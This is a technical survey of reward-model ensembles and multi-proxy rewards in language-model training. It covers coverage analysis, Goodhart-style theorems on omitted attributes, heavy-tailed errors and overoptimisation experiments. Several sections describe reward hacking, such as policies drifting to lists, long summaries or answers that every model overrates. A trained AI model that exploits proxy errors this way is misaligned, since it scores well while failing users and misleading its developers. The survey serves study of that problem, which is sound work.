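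Wang and colleagues tested the rule by training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless. A response counted as a success if a larger reward model not used in training rated it above the starting model's median on both properties. Adding transformed rewards gave more successes than the best of nine weighted sums of the raw rewards, at every distance from the starting model. The advantage appeared even close to the starting model, where little reward hacking occurs, which suggests that the preference for balance helped. Further away, the weighted sum got worse and the gap grew much larger.

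The test measures success by the same goal the rule was derived from, so it favours the rule over a weighted sum. It shows that the rule works for users who want both properties. It doesn't show that most users want both, and no people rated the responses.

The choice of reference matters, because in a test on helpfulness alone, applying the log-sigmoid without a reference gave worse results than using the raw reward. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues could use a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they estimated a high percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. The references also serve as weights, because lowering the reference for one property makes it easier to satisfy and shifts training towards the others. Someone still has to decide what score is good enough on each property, but users may find this easier than deciding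 how many units of one score to trade for another.

The independence assumption becomes more doubtful as the number of proxies grows. If two reward models measure nearly the same property and a response has a 50% chance of being good on it, the chance of being good on both is still about 50%, but multiplying the two probabilities gives 25%. With ten near-copies, multiplying gives about 0.1%. Each copy makes the combined reward more sensitive to that property, so a property shared by many proxies can dominate the combined reward.

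## Whether a set of proxies covers what the user cares about

Near-copies of a reward model measure almost nothing that the first copy missed. Coverage depends on which rewards a developer can build by mixing the proxies. For the set to be "rich and diverse" enough, the user's true reward must be one of these mixtures or close to one:

R*(x, y) = a · (w_1R_1(x, y) + ... + w_NR_N(x, y)) + b(x)

Here a is a positive number and b(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so neither affects which answer is best. Under a KL penalty, a does affect how far training moves the policy, but the developer can offset this by changing β.

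If the weights can have any sign, the rewards of this form make up the span of the proxies, apart from the constants b(x). Non-negative weights allow a smaller set. Suppose one proxy rewards completeness plus length and another rewards length alone. A user who wants completeness and doesn't care about length needs the first proxy minus the second, which is in the span but is not a non-negative mixture. Adding a proxy for brevity would solve this. ArmoRM similarly subtracts a multiple of verbosity from its other objectives.

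A mixture could count as "close" to the true reward if it is within ε of it on every output. Optimizing that mixture gives a regret of at most 2ε, but nobody can check every output. The average error is easier to estimate, and a model from the economics of pay relates this error to lost value.

### The linear agency model

Feltham and Xie (1994) analysed the problem of an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can't observe the worker's effort directly. *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard* (Budde, 2007) uses their model to study a management system that rates employees on several measures at once.

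The worker chooses an effort for each task, a = (a_1, ..., a_n). This effort is worth f·a = f_1a_1 + ... + f_na_n to the employer and costs the worker |a|²/2. The employer can't base pay on f·a itself, only on measures y_1·a, ..., y_m·a. If the employer pays s_i for each unit of measure i, the worker does best by choosing

a = s_1y_1 + ... + s_my_m

The worker's effort is therefore always in the span of the measures. Its value net of its cost is

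f·a − |a|²/2 = |f|²/2 − |f − a|²/2

The employer should set the pay so that a is the closest vector to f in the span of the measures. The loss is then half the squared length of the part of f that the measures don't cover.

In a reward-training version of this model, the measures are proxies, the payments s_i are their weights, and the cost of effort acts like the KL penalty. The payments don't have to sum to one, since their total sets how strongly the worker responds, much as 1/β does for a policy.

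The table shows what different measures achieve when f = (1, 1, 1).

| Measures | Signs allowed | Best effort | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) | Any | (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 |
| (1,0,0), (0,1,0) | Any | (1, 1, 0) | 1.0 |
| (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,1,1) | Any | (1, 1, 1) | 1.5 |
| (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,2,1) | Any | (1, 1, 1) | 1.5 |
| (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,2,1) | Non-negative | (1, 1.2, 0.6) | 1.4 |

With only the first two measures, the worker ignores the third task and the value is 1.0 out of a possible 1.5. Adding the measure (0,1,1) recovers the missing 0.5, even though it doesn't distinguish the third task from the second. The second measure, (0,1,0), then gets a weight of zero, because f = (1,0,0) + (0,1,1). If the added measure is (0,2,1) instead, reaching the full value requires a weight of −1 on the second measure, so an employer limited to non-negative weights loses 0.1.

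The accuracy of the proxies matters as well as their coverage. Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. In Budde's *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (2006), a single measure y with noise variance σ² is worth (f·y)² / (2(y·y + rσ²)), where r is the worker's risk aversion. With rσ² = 6, the measure (1,1,1) is worth only 0.5, while a noiseless (1,1,0) is worth 1.0. Thiele's *Aggregating Performance Measures in Multi-Task Agencies* similarly finds that enough informative measures can remove the distortion, but that doing so is optimal only if the same combination also gives the most precise evaluation. Unlike a worker, a policy doesn't need payment for bearing risk, but inaccurate proxies cause other problems.

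The geometry carries over to a policy trained with a strong KL penalty (large β). Expanding the exact solution shows that training on R* could improve the penalised objective by about Var(R*)/2β, and that training on a mixture R̂ instead loses about Var(R* − R̂)/2β of that improvement. Both variances are over the starting model's answers to the same prompt. The best mixture is therefore the one found by linear regression of the user's scores on the proxies, and it captures a share of the improvement equal to the regression's R-squared. If the proxies explain 80% of the variation in the user's scores, training on the best mixture captures about 80% of the possible improvement. These approximations hold only near the starting model.

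### Many proxies can measure one thing

Suppose the employer already has the measure (1,0,0) and adds a near-copy, (1,0.01,0). Together they span the first two tasks, so in theory combining them can raise the value from 0.5 to 1.0. But this requires a weight of −99 on the first measure and 100 on the second. If each measure had an independent error of 0.01, the combination would have an error of about 1.4, as large as the signal. With non-negative weights, the near-copy raises the value only from 0.50 to 0.51.

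Principal-component analysis gives a rough count of how many different things a set of proxies measures. It finds uncorrelated combinations of the scores and the share of the variation that each one accounts for. If N proxies have equal variance and every pair has correlation ρ, one common summary of the result is

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ²)

Ten proxies with a pairwise correlation of 0.95 count as 1.1 uncorrelated proxies, and ten with a correlation of 0.5 count as 3.1. A high count doesn't show that the proxies cover what the user cares about. Ten uncorrelated proxies for grammar, tone and layout would count as ten and could all miss factual errors. A component that accounts for little variation may matter a great deal if it represents a rare but serious fault.

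The same applies to an analysis of human choices. It can find the main ways people's judgements differ on the answers they saw, but a criterion will barely show up if those answers hardly varied on it.

Adding reward models doesn't necessarily add criteria. In one experiment, Rame and colleagues trained assistants on four reward models and averaged the resulting networks. All four judged whether an answer was adequate, though they differed in architecture and training procedure. Using several such models may cancel some of their individual errors, but it doesn't add a criterion the way a separate reward for factuality does.

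Near-copies also create a loophole in Budde's definition of a balanced scorecard. A set of measures is balanced if every change in effort that affects one measure also affects another measure or the employer's value. Budde's proposition is that a balanced set always allows the best possible effort. Two copies of (1,0,0) meet this definition, because anything that changes one changes the other, yet they leave two thirds of f uncovered. The proposition holds if the measures are also linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, because balance then implies that f is in their span.

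### Omitted criteria that compete with measured ones

In the table, the worker simply ignores a task that no measure covers. The result is worse if work on the measured tasks makes the omitted one harder. Suppose two tasks are equally valuable, only the first has a measure, and effort costs

½(a_1² + a_2² + 2c·a_1a_2)

Under Budde's 2006 formula, the employer can then reach (1 − c)/2 of the possible value. When the tasks are independent (c = 0), this is 50%. When doing one task makes the other easier (c = −0.5), it rises to 75%, because the worker also does some of the second task. When the tasks compete (c = 0.5), it falls to 25%, and each unit gained on the first task reduces the second by half a unit.

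Rame and colleagues observed such a conflict in visual grounding, where a model draws a box around the object that a phrase describes. They trained three models, each with a reward for accuracy on small, medium or large objects. Training for small objects reduced accuracy on large ones. An equal average of the three models recovered the starting model's performance, so covering every size prevented the harm but didn't improve performance overall.

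Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when optimisation continues indefinitely. Their model makes the following assumptions.

- The state of the world has L attributes, and the user's utility rises with each of them.
- Resources are limited. A cost function also rises with every attribute, and only states with a cost of at most zero are feasible.
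- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The proxy depends on fewer than L attributes and rises with each one it includes.
- The system keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can be.

They first prove that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the system could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase one in the proxy. The result holds even when the proxy includes 99 of 100 attributes.

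Their second theorem gives a condition under which optimising the proxy eventually pushes utility below any level we choose, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than the chosen level. This condition is also necessary for the result to hold for all proxies. It is met, for example, when utility and cost are both sums over the attributes, the cost of each attribute rises at at least some minimum rate, and the extra utility per unit of resources spent on each attribute shrinks towards zero.

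Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. Maximizing a proxy that adds only two attributes sets those two to 7.07 and the others to zero, for a utility of 14.1. In their simulation, utility rose at first and then ended below its starting point for every choice of two attributes. It could not fall without limit, because the squares of negative values also count toward the 100.

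Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* uses a simpler example that can show an unlimited fall in utility. Utility is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The proxy is happiness alone, and beauty can't fall below zero. The table shows one possible path from x = y = 3, on which the system uses up spare resources before it reduces beauty.

| Stage | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
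|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| No spare resources left | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Some beauty given up | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Gaining the last 0.25 of happiness lowers beauty by 2 units. If beauty could fall to −20, happiness would end only 0.07 higher, and utility would fall to −15.7.

### Objections to the assumptions

Neth makes two objections to the second theorem. First, the theorem doesn't show that optimisation does harm in any particular case, because the omitted attributes may be unable to fall far enough. If the example starts at x = y = 2 instead, utility rises from 4 to 4.25, even though the theorem's condition holds. Second, the condition excludes every utility function with a lower limit. For example, it excludes one that can never fall below −100, even though a drop from 50 to −90 would still be a disaster.

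Neth proposes a condition that depends only on how the user ranks the states. It holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum now and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. If optimisation then drives all omitted attributes to their minimum, the user ends up worse off. The example meets this condition from the first starting point, where utility is 6 and no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but not from the second.

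This test is more useful for a developer, who can ask whether the user would rather keep the starting model than have any summariser with the worst possible factuality. Most users probably would, so omitting factuality would be dangerous. The same users might accept the worst possible tone in return for better content.

Both versions still assume that reducing an omitted attribute frees resources the system can use elsewhere. A language model has limited length to work with, so it must trade completeness against brevity, but it is less clear that politeness uses up anything needed for accuracy. Both versions also describe the end of optimisation, whereas a KL penalty normally stops training much earlier.

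### Remedies that need information about the omissions

One remedy is to hold the omitted attributes at their current values. If the proxy reflects the user's trade-offs among the remaining attributes, any increase in it then also increases the user's utility. In the example, keeping beauty at 3 allows happiness to reach 3.58 and utility to reach 6.58, close to the maximum of 6.64. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

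The KL penalty is a crude way to do this, because it discourages all changes in the policy's outputs. For large β, the average of an omitted criterion C changes by about Cov(C, R̂)/β, where the covariance is over the starting model's answers. C therefore falls early in training only if answers that score well on the mixture tend to score badly on C. If the two are uncorrelated, C hardly changes at first but can still fall later.

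The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that without further restrictions, the best guarantee comes from switching the system off immediately, since the system might destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. They therefore assume an efficient system, which reduces an omitted attribute only when doing so increases the proxy. If the proxy contains the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources, small increases in the proxy also increase true utility, but the user has to update the proxy before the system moves too far.

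Combining the remedies works better in theory. At each step, the proxy contains the attributes that matter most and least per unit of resources, and the system leaves the other attributes unchanged. With suitably curved utility and cost functions, this leads to the best possible state.

Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute, and how much it matters, in every state the system reaches. A developer who could do that would have little need for an incomplete proxy. The remedy is more realistic when the developer knows all the criteria but can measure only a few at a time, though it doesn't help with a criterion that nobody has thought of.

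### How much a reward must specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the user's preferences a proxy must contain to be safe under strong optimisation. They consider rewards that depend only on the final outcome and a system that knows its environment well enough to find the best policy for the proxy. Their Theorem 1 is

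information in the proxy ≥ (1/p) · KL(V† ‖ q)

The left side is the number of bits the proxy carries about the true reward. V† is the lowest acceptable performance. The number q is slightly above the performance from optimising an arbitrary reward, and the KL divergence compares two coin tosses with probabilities V† and q. The number p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable system could bring about any particular outcome.

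With V† = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the divergence is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A person's choice between two answers gives at most one bit, so a reward model trained on such choices would need at least 2.3 million of them. The factor 1/p arises because the proxy must rank outcomes correctly in many environments, and an outcome possible in one may be impossible in another.

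Marklund and colleagues informally estimate that a coding agent might need millions or billions of terabytes, which they regard as prohibitive. Part of this estimate seems too high, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of 1/q. It would reach a terabyte only if q were smaller than 1/2^(8 trillion).

A more important limitation is that Theorem 1 treats the true rewards of different outcomes as independent, so learning that one explosion is bad would reveal nothing about the next. Theorem 2 relaxes this assumption by giving all outcomes in a group the same reward, but the rewards of different groups are still independent. In Theorem 2, p is the chance of reaching a group, which Marklund and colleagues argue could remain tiny if similar outcomes are possible in the same environments. But if the groups are broad and a system can almost always reach at least one particular group,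 p is close to 1 and the bound in the example falls to about 2.3 bits.

The argument for many proxies rests on nearly the opposite assumption. If a user's reward is a weighted sum of 20 known criteria, 20 weights determine the reward of every outcome, and storing them at 10 bits each takes only 200 bits. The disagreement is about how much structure human preferences have. A manageable set of proxies could cover most of what people care about if a few general criteria account for it. But if preferences consist largely of unrelated exceptions, the theorem implies that no set of practical size would be safe under unlimited optimisation.

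### From one proxy to five

Rame and colleagues tested whether adding proxies helps. They trained five captioning networks, each on a different metric (BLEU1, BLEU4, ROUGE, METEOR or CIDEr), averaged between one and five of them with equal coefficients, and scored each average on all five metrics. Each added network extended the range of metrics on which the average did well. The average of all five improved on the starting network for every metric except CIDEr, which the starting network had already been trained on.

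This is some evidence for coverage, because the averages of fewer than five networks also did better on a wider range of metrics. But it is limited:

- Once all five networks are in the average, no metric is left to stand for a criterion that the developer missed.
- The metrics overlap heavily.
- The charts cover 13 of the 31 possible combinations of networks.
- Averaging more networks may help even if they all train on the same reward. A comparison with five networks trained separately on BLEU1 would show how much of the improvement comes from the variety of rewards.

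A stronger test would train on several proxies and then ask people to judge the results on something that none of the proxies measures.

Developers can also write many criteria as a rubric, a checklist that a language model uses to grade each answer. A rubric is easy to extend, and its total score is a weighted sum of its items. But it can have the same kinds of gaps. Suppose a rubric for medical answers lists ten facts that a good answer should include. An answer with all ten facts and five false statements gets full marks if no item penalises false statements. Adding an item that does would fix this, but splitting the ten facts into twenty more detailed items would not.

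### Knowing when to stop adding proxies

A test that uses only known criteria cannot reveal an unknown one. In the agency model, an employer with the measures (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) would see the same scores whether f was (1,1,0) or (1,1,1). The measures are complete in the first case but miss a third of the possible value in the second. Neth similarly points out that a system can do well on a whole set of proxies that still omits a feature nobody can measure.

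The best way to check whether the proxies cover what users care about is to ask for overall judgements, because a user can prefer one answer to another without being able to say why. The developer can then test how well the mixture predicts the choices of people who had no part in designing it. Suppose it predicts 75% of their choices, and the same people repeat their choices 90% of the time when they see a pair again. The gap suggests that the mixture is missing something, but it could also come from inaccurate proxies, the wrong weights or a reward that isn't a weighted sum. To find the cause, the developer would still have to look at the answers on which the mixture and the users disagree.

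A small gap is less informative. If every answer from the starting model is polite, politeness will never affect anyone's choices, so leaving it out of the mixture will not make predictions of those choices any worse. Training on that mixture might then produce rude answers. Developers therefore need to repeat the check on answers from the trained policy, and again whenever training moves it much further.

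Users' complaints can also help decide when to stop looking for new criteria. Suppose 200 randomly chosen users each name the most serious fault in the answers they received, and 12 faults come up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard method for unseen categories, puts the chance that the next user names a new fault at about 12/200, or 6%. When this number is low, more interviews of the same kind will probably reveal few new criteria. But the estimate doesn't measure how serious the remaining faults are, and it leaves out harms that users don't notice.

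Another reply is to optimise less when coverage is in doubt. In the example with happiness and beauty, stopping at 3.58 would have kept almost all of the possible benefit. Theorem 3 of Marklund and colleagues gives this some general support. They prove that for any limit on the bits a proxy may carry, however small, some proxy optimised to some strength does better than the best policy chosen without any information. This requires that the equally good uninformed policies sometimes differ in their true results. The theorem doesn't show how to find that strength, or that it exists for the proxy a developer already has.

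In practice, the developer has to notice when true utility starts to fall. Neth points out that this is difficult, because the effects may take time to appear and other events may cause the decline or hide it. Stopping early also gives up value if the proxies were complete. The sensible amount of optimisation therefore depends on how likely the developer is to have missed a criterion and how much harm that omission could do.

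## Errors inside the learned proxies and what averaging removes

Even if a set of proxies covers everything a user cares about, each learned proxy still makes errors. Combining many reward models may cancel these errors, depending on what the models estimate.

In an ensemble, every model estimates the same reward, R*. Model i gives an output the score R* + e_i, where e_i is its error, so the average of N models is R* + (e_1 + ... + e_N)/N. Independent errors partly cancel, while the true reward is unchanged. In a mixture with weights w_i, each model estimates a different criterion, C_i, with error e_i, so the total error is w_1e_1 + ... + w_Ne_N. If the factuality model overrates an output, the brevity model's score contains no information that could correct the error.

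Suppose all true scores and errors are independent and have variance 1. Averaging ten estimates of one reward leaves an error variance of 0.1 against a true variance of 1. An equal mixture of ten criteria also has an error variance of 0.1, but the variance of the user's true reward is 0.1 too, because high scores on some criteria offset low scores on others. The mixture is therefore no more reliable than a single model. It is more reliable if the criteria are positively correlated, since each proxy then also provides some information about the other criteria.

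Mixing reward models doesn't reduce a bias they all share. If the factuality, helpfulness and tone models each overrate long answers by 0.5, every mixture of them also overrates them by 0.5, because the weights sum to one.

A developer can also average several models of each criterion and then mix the averages. If a user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and each criterion's model has an independent error with variance 1, the mixture's error variance is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Averaging four independent models of the first criterion cuts this to 0.20, while averaging four of the second cuts it only to 0.65. Extra models help most on the criteria with the largest weights, but the developer has to know the weights to add them there.

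### How correlation limits averaging

Let every model's error have variance 1 and every pair of errors have correlation ρ. The error variance of the average is then

ρ + (1 − ρ)/N

With an error correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging ten models leaves 0.55 of a single model's error variance, and no number of models can get it below 0.5. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as an effective number of independent models, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), which is 1.8 in this case. For panels of four real reward models, they found an effective number of about 1.5, which implies an average error correlation of about 0.56. The true effective number may be higher, because they measured errors against another learned model, and they prove that noise in such a reference looks exactly like an error that all the models share.

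In best-of-n sampling, the system writes n answers and returns the one with the highest learned score. Suppose true scores are normally distributed with variance 1, and errors are normal with variance v and independent of the true scores. The best of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so with n = 1,000 the winning answer has a learned score of about 3.24√(1 + v). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the share of such a score that reflects true reward, which is 1/(1 + v) here. The true gain is therefore about 3.24/√(1 + v).

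| Reward used for selection | Error variance | Learned score of the winner | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| Ten models, ρ = 0.5 | 0.55 | 4.04 | 2.60 |
| Unlimited models, ρ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.97 | 2.65 |
| Ten models, independent errors | 0.1 | 3.40 | 3.09 |
| No error | 0 | 3.24 | 3.24 |

Going from ten models to an unlimited number adds only 0.05, while keeping ten models and halving their correlation to 0.25 adds 0.21. A developer who already has several models should therefore look for less correlated ones before increasing the number.

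In this calculation, true reward always rises with stricter selection, but more slowly than the learned score. Gao and colleagues point out that this contradicts their experiments, in which true reward eventually fell. Real errors must break one of the assumptions, either by having a different distribution or by depending on the true reward.

### Rare, very large errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that heavy-tailed errors can erase the whole gain from optimisation. When errors are heavy-tailed, an answer with a very high learned score is usually an ordinary answer with an enormous error, whereas with normally distributed errors it is usually both good and overrated.

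For example, suppose half of all answers are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of −1. Suppose also that, for both kinds, the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for any t above 1.

| Lowest learned score accepted | Share of answers accepted | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 1 in 14 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 1 in 99 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 1 in 940 | 0.29 |
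| 100 | 1 in a million | 0.03 |

Mild selection, with a cutoff score of 2, works well because every good answer passes, while a bad answer needs an error above 3. With a cutoff of 100, a good answer needs an error above 99 and a bad one needs an error above 101, which is almost as likely. Strict selection therefore accepts good and bad answers about equally often.

Averaging makes such errors smaller but leaves them heavy-tailed. A very large average error nearly always comes from one model's huge error. With five independent models, the chance that the average error exceeds a high threshold t is therefore about 5/(5t)³, or 1/25 of the chance for one model. The true reward still returns to zero as selection gets stricter. The median of the five scores is much safer, because its error exceeds t only if at least three models make errors that large on the same answer, which has a chance of about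 10/t⁹. If the models share their errors, the median loses this advantage.

A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem either. In the same example, a policy could leave 99.9% of its answers unchanged and devote the other 0.1% to answers with errors above 1,000. This would raise the average learned reward by 1.5 with a divergence of only 0.013. If the errors were normal with the same variance, the same rise would require a divergence of at least 0.69, about 50 times as much. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy reaches an average as high as we like with a divergence as close to zero as we like. If the true reward has a light tail, that policy is hardly better than the starting model. They add that training wouldn't necessarily find such a policy.

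They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores that one model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 outputs from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. An adversarial search for high-scoring text also found little to exploit. Using its best result in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by about 0.02 at a divergence of 13. These models seem to have light tails, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't exclude rare failures.

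### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the true reward is unbounded and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They therefore suspect that the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments comes from errors that depend on the true reward.

In their example, the errors average zero at every level of quality and still do harm. True reward is normally distributed with variance 1. The learned reward is exact except for mediocre answers, those whose true reward is within one unit of the average, where it has a normally distributed error with variance 4. The table shows the results for answers with a learned reward above 3.

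| Reward | Share of accepted answers that are mediocre | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 97% | 0.3 |
| Ten models, ρ = 0.5 | 94% | 0.6 |
| Ten models, independent errors | 3% | 3.2 |

With one model, even stricter selection accepts almost only mediocre answers. Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit of the average true reward, but the limit is 1 because selection still favours the best of the mediocre answers. Averaging ten independent models solves the problem here, but averaging ten models with a correlation of 0.5 hardly helps.

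Afrin and Shihab prove a bound that holds however the errors depend on quality, as long as the errors' tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. The answer chosen from K candidates is then, on average, at most 2√(2v log K) worse than the best one. For 1,000 answers and v = 0.55, this comes to 5.5, which is more than the entire possible gain of 3.24, so the bound does not rule out doing worse than picking at random. It guarantees some improvement only when v is below about 0.19, which no ensemble can reach if its members' errors have a correlation of 0.5.

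### Where an ensemble's policy ends up

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give the exact cost of a reward model's errors under a KL penalty. They compare the best policy for the learned reward R* + e with the ideal policy, which is the best one for R* at the same β. Since the penalised optimum multiplies each output's probability by exp(reward/β), the learned reward gives the ideal policy multiplied by exp(e/β) and rescaled. One way to write the resulting loss of true reward is

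loss = −Cov(R*, exp(e/β) / E[exp(e/β)])

with the covariance and the average taken over the ideal policy's outputs. The loss is large when the model overrates outputs with low true reward.

Small differences in error can matter a great deal when β is small. Suppose the starting model produces two outputs equally often, one with true reward 1 and the other 0. The learned reward scores the good output correctly but overrates the bad one by e. At β = 0.1, the policy gives the good output 88% of the time if e is 0.8 and 12% of the time if e is 1.2. At β = 0.5, the same change in e lowers that share only from 60% to 40%.

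If the errors are independent of the true reward, the covariance is zero and the policy loses no true reward at that β, but it diverges further from the starting model. With normal scores and errors, as in the best-of-1,000 example, its divergence is 1 + v times as large for the same true reward.

Their theorem on ensembles is the cleanest statement of both the case for averaging and its limit. Suppose a developer draws n reward models independently from the same distribution, for example by repeating the training with different random seeds, and all the rewards are bounded. Let r̄ be the average reward model this process would produce over infinitely many runs. As n grows, the policy trained on the ensemble approaches the true reward of the policy trained on r̄, and the expected difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. That policy is the ideal one if r̄ = R*, meaning that the errors average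 to zero on every output. (An error that is the same for every answer to a prompt would also be harmless.)

In the two-output example at β = 0.1, suppose e, the amount by which a model overrates the bad output, is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. About one model in six overrates the bad output by more than 1, and its policy gives that output most of the time. Averaging ten independent models reduces the chance of this to below 1 in 1,000. But if the training process makes models overrate the bad output by 1.2 on average, averaging more of them only brings the policy closer to one that gives the good output 12% of the time.

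A developer can't use the theorem to decide how many models to train, because the constant in front of 1/√n can be as large as exp(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest reward. For M = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about five billion, so the bound guarantees nothing for any ensemble a developer could afford. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no ensemble experiments of their own and rely on earlier experiments.

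### Experiments on overoptimisation

Measuring true reward is expensive when it requires people, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from the labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score followed

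best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance.

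In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had no measurable benefit beyond stopping the policy earlier. The gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for the effect of the amount of preference data.

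In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a similar design to test ensembles. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. In half of the experiments they reversed 25% of the labels at random, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

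With best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones over using the models individually. Plain averaging still overoptimised when the labels were noisy, but the other two rules did not. In reinforcement learning, those two rules prevented overoptimisation when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. Going from three models to four helped, but a fifth usually added little.

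This design favours ensembles because reversing labels at random adds errors unrelated to an answer's content. Human annotators, by contrast, may consistently prefer longer or more confident answers, and all five models would learn that preference.

### Errors that every model shares

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles on real human preferences. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each version five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. At the middle size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than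 half the time.

Ensembles of five models with different pretraining worked best. On Reddit summaries, using the largest models, the summary these ensembles chose was scored higher than the starting policy's by a still bigger reward model 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. How the scores were combined made little difference, and the plain average was usually the best or close to it. Since the minimum and the median depend on each model's arbitrary zero point, Eisenstein and colleagues added a training term that pulls each pair's scores towards zero.

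Even the most varied ensembles shared some errors, which reinforcement learning then amplified:

- When they trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to roughly 50%. In the preference data it was about 8% for both preferred and rejected answers.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest sequence of characters they had in common with the original post also doubled.
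- News summaries trained for factuality became shorter and left out numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy to outputs so unlike the preference data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. In the terms of Monteiro Paes and colleagues' theorem, r̄ itself is higher for lists.

Penalising disagreement can't catch errors that all the models share. Suppose each model's error on an answer is c + u_i, where c is common to all the models and u_i is specific to model i. The differences between their scores depend only on the u_i. Afrin and Shihab prove a general version of this limit. If we raise our estimate of an answer's true quality by any amount and lower every model's error by the same amount, all the scores stay the same. The scores alone therefore can't distinguish a good answer from one that every model overrates. That requires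 outside evidence, such as human judgements or an exact check of the answer.

The evaluator can also share the ensemble's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their ensembles with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. When they instead used a separate language model, PaLM 2, as the judge, they found more reward hacking.

### Cheaper ensembles

Scoring each answer with several models multiplies the compute required. In 2024, Rame and others proposed weight-averaged reward models, which average the models' parameters into one network. *PIRA* (2025) says this method is more stable when the outputs change during training, and that ordinary ensembles give only partial protection. But averaging parameters works best for networks that share a starting point, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same pretraining make more similar errors. A developer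 who averages parameters to save compute may lose some of the variety in errors that makes ensembles useful.

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) try to create variety inside a single model. They copy certain layers of a language model eight times to make eight "experts". One is always active, and a small router chooses among the other seven for each token. After training on preferences, they merge the experts into one ordinary network, with 75% of the weight on the always-active expert and the rest spread over the other seven. They tune those seven weights on 1,000 preference pairs.

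On TinyLlama-1.1B, the merged model scored a batch of answers in 0.38 seconds, while an ensemble of four took 1.54 seconds. Training took two hours instead of four. Fu and Xue trained policies on the merged model's reward and on the plain average, and used GPT-4.1 nano to compare their answers. With six experts active per token during training, the merged model's policy won 22.0% of comparisons and lost 17.6%, with the rest tied. With four active, it won 11.8% and lost 17.1%.

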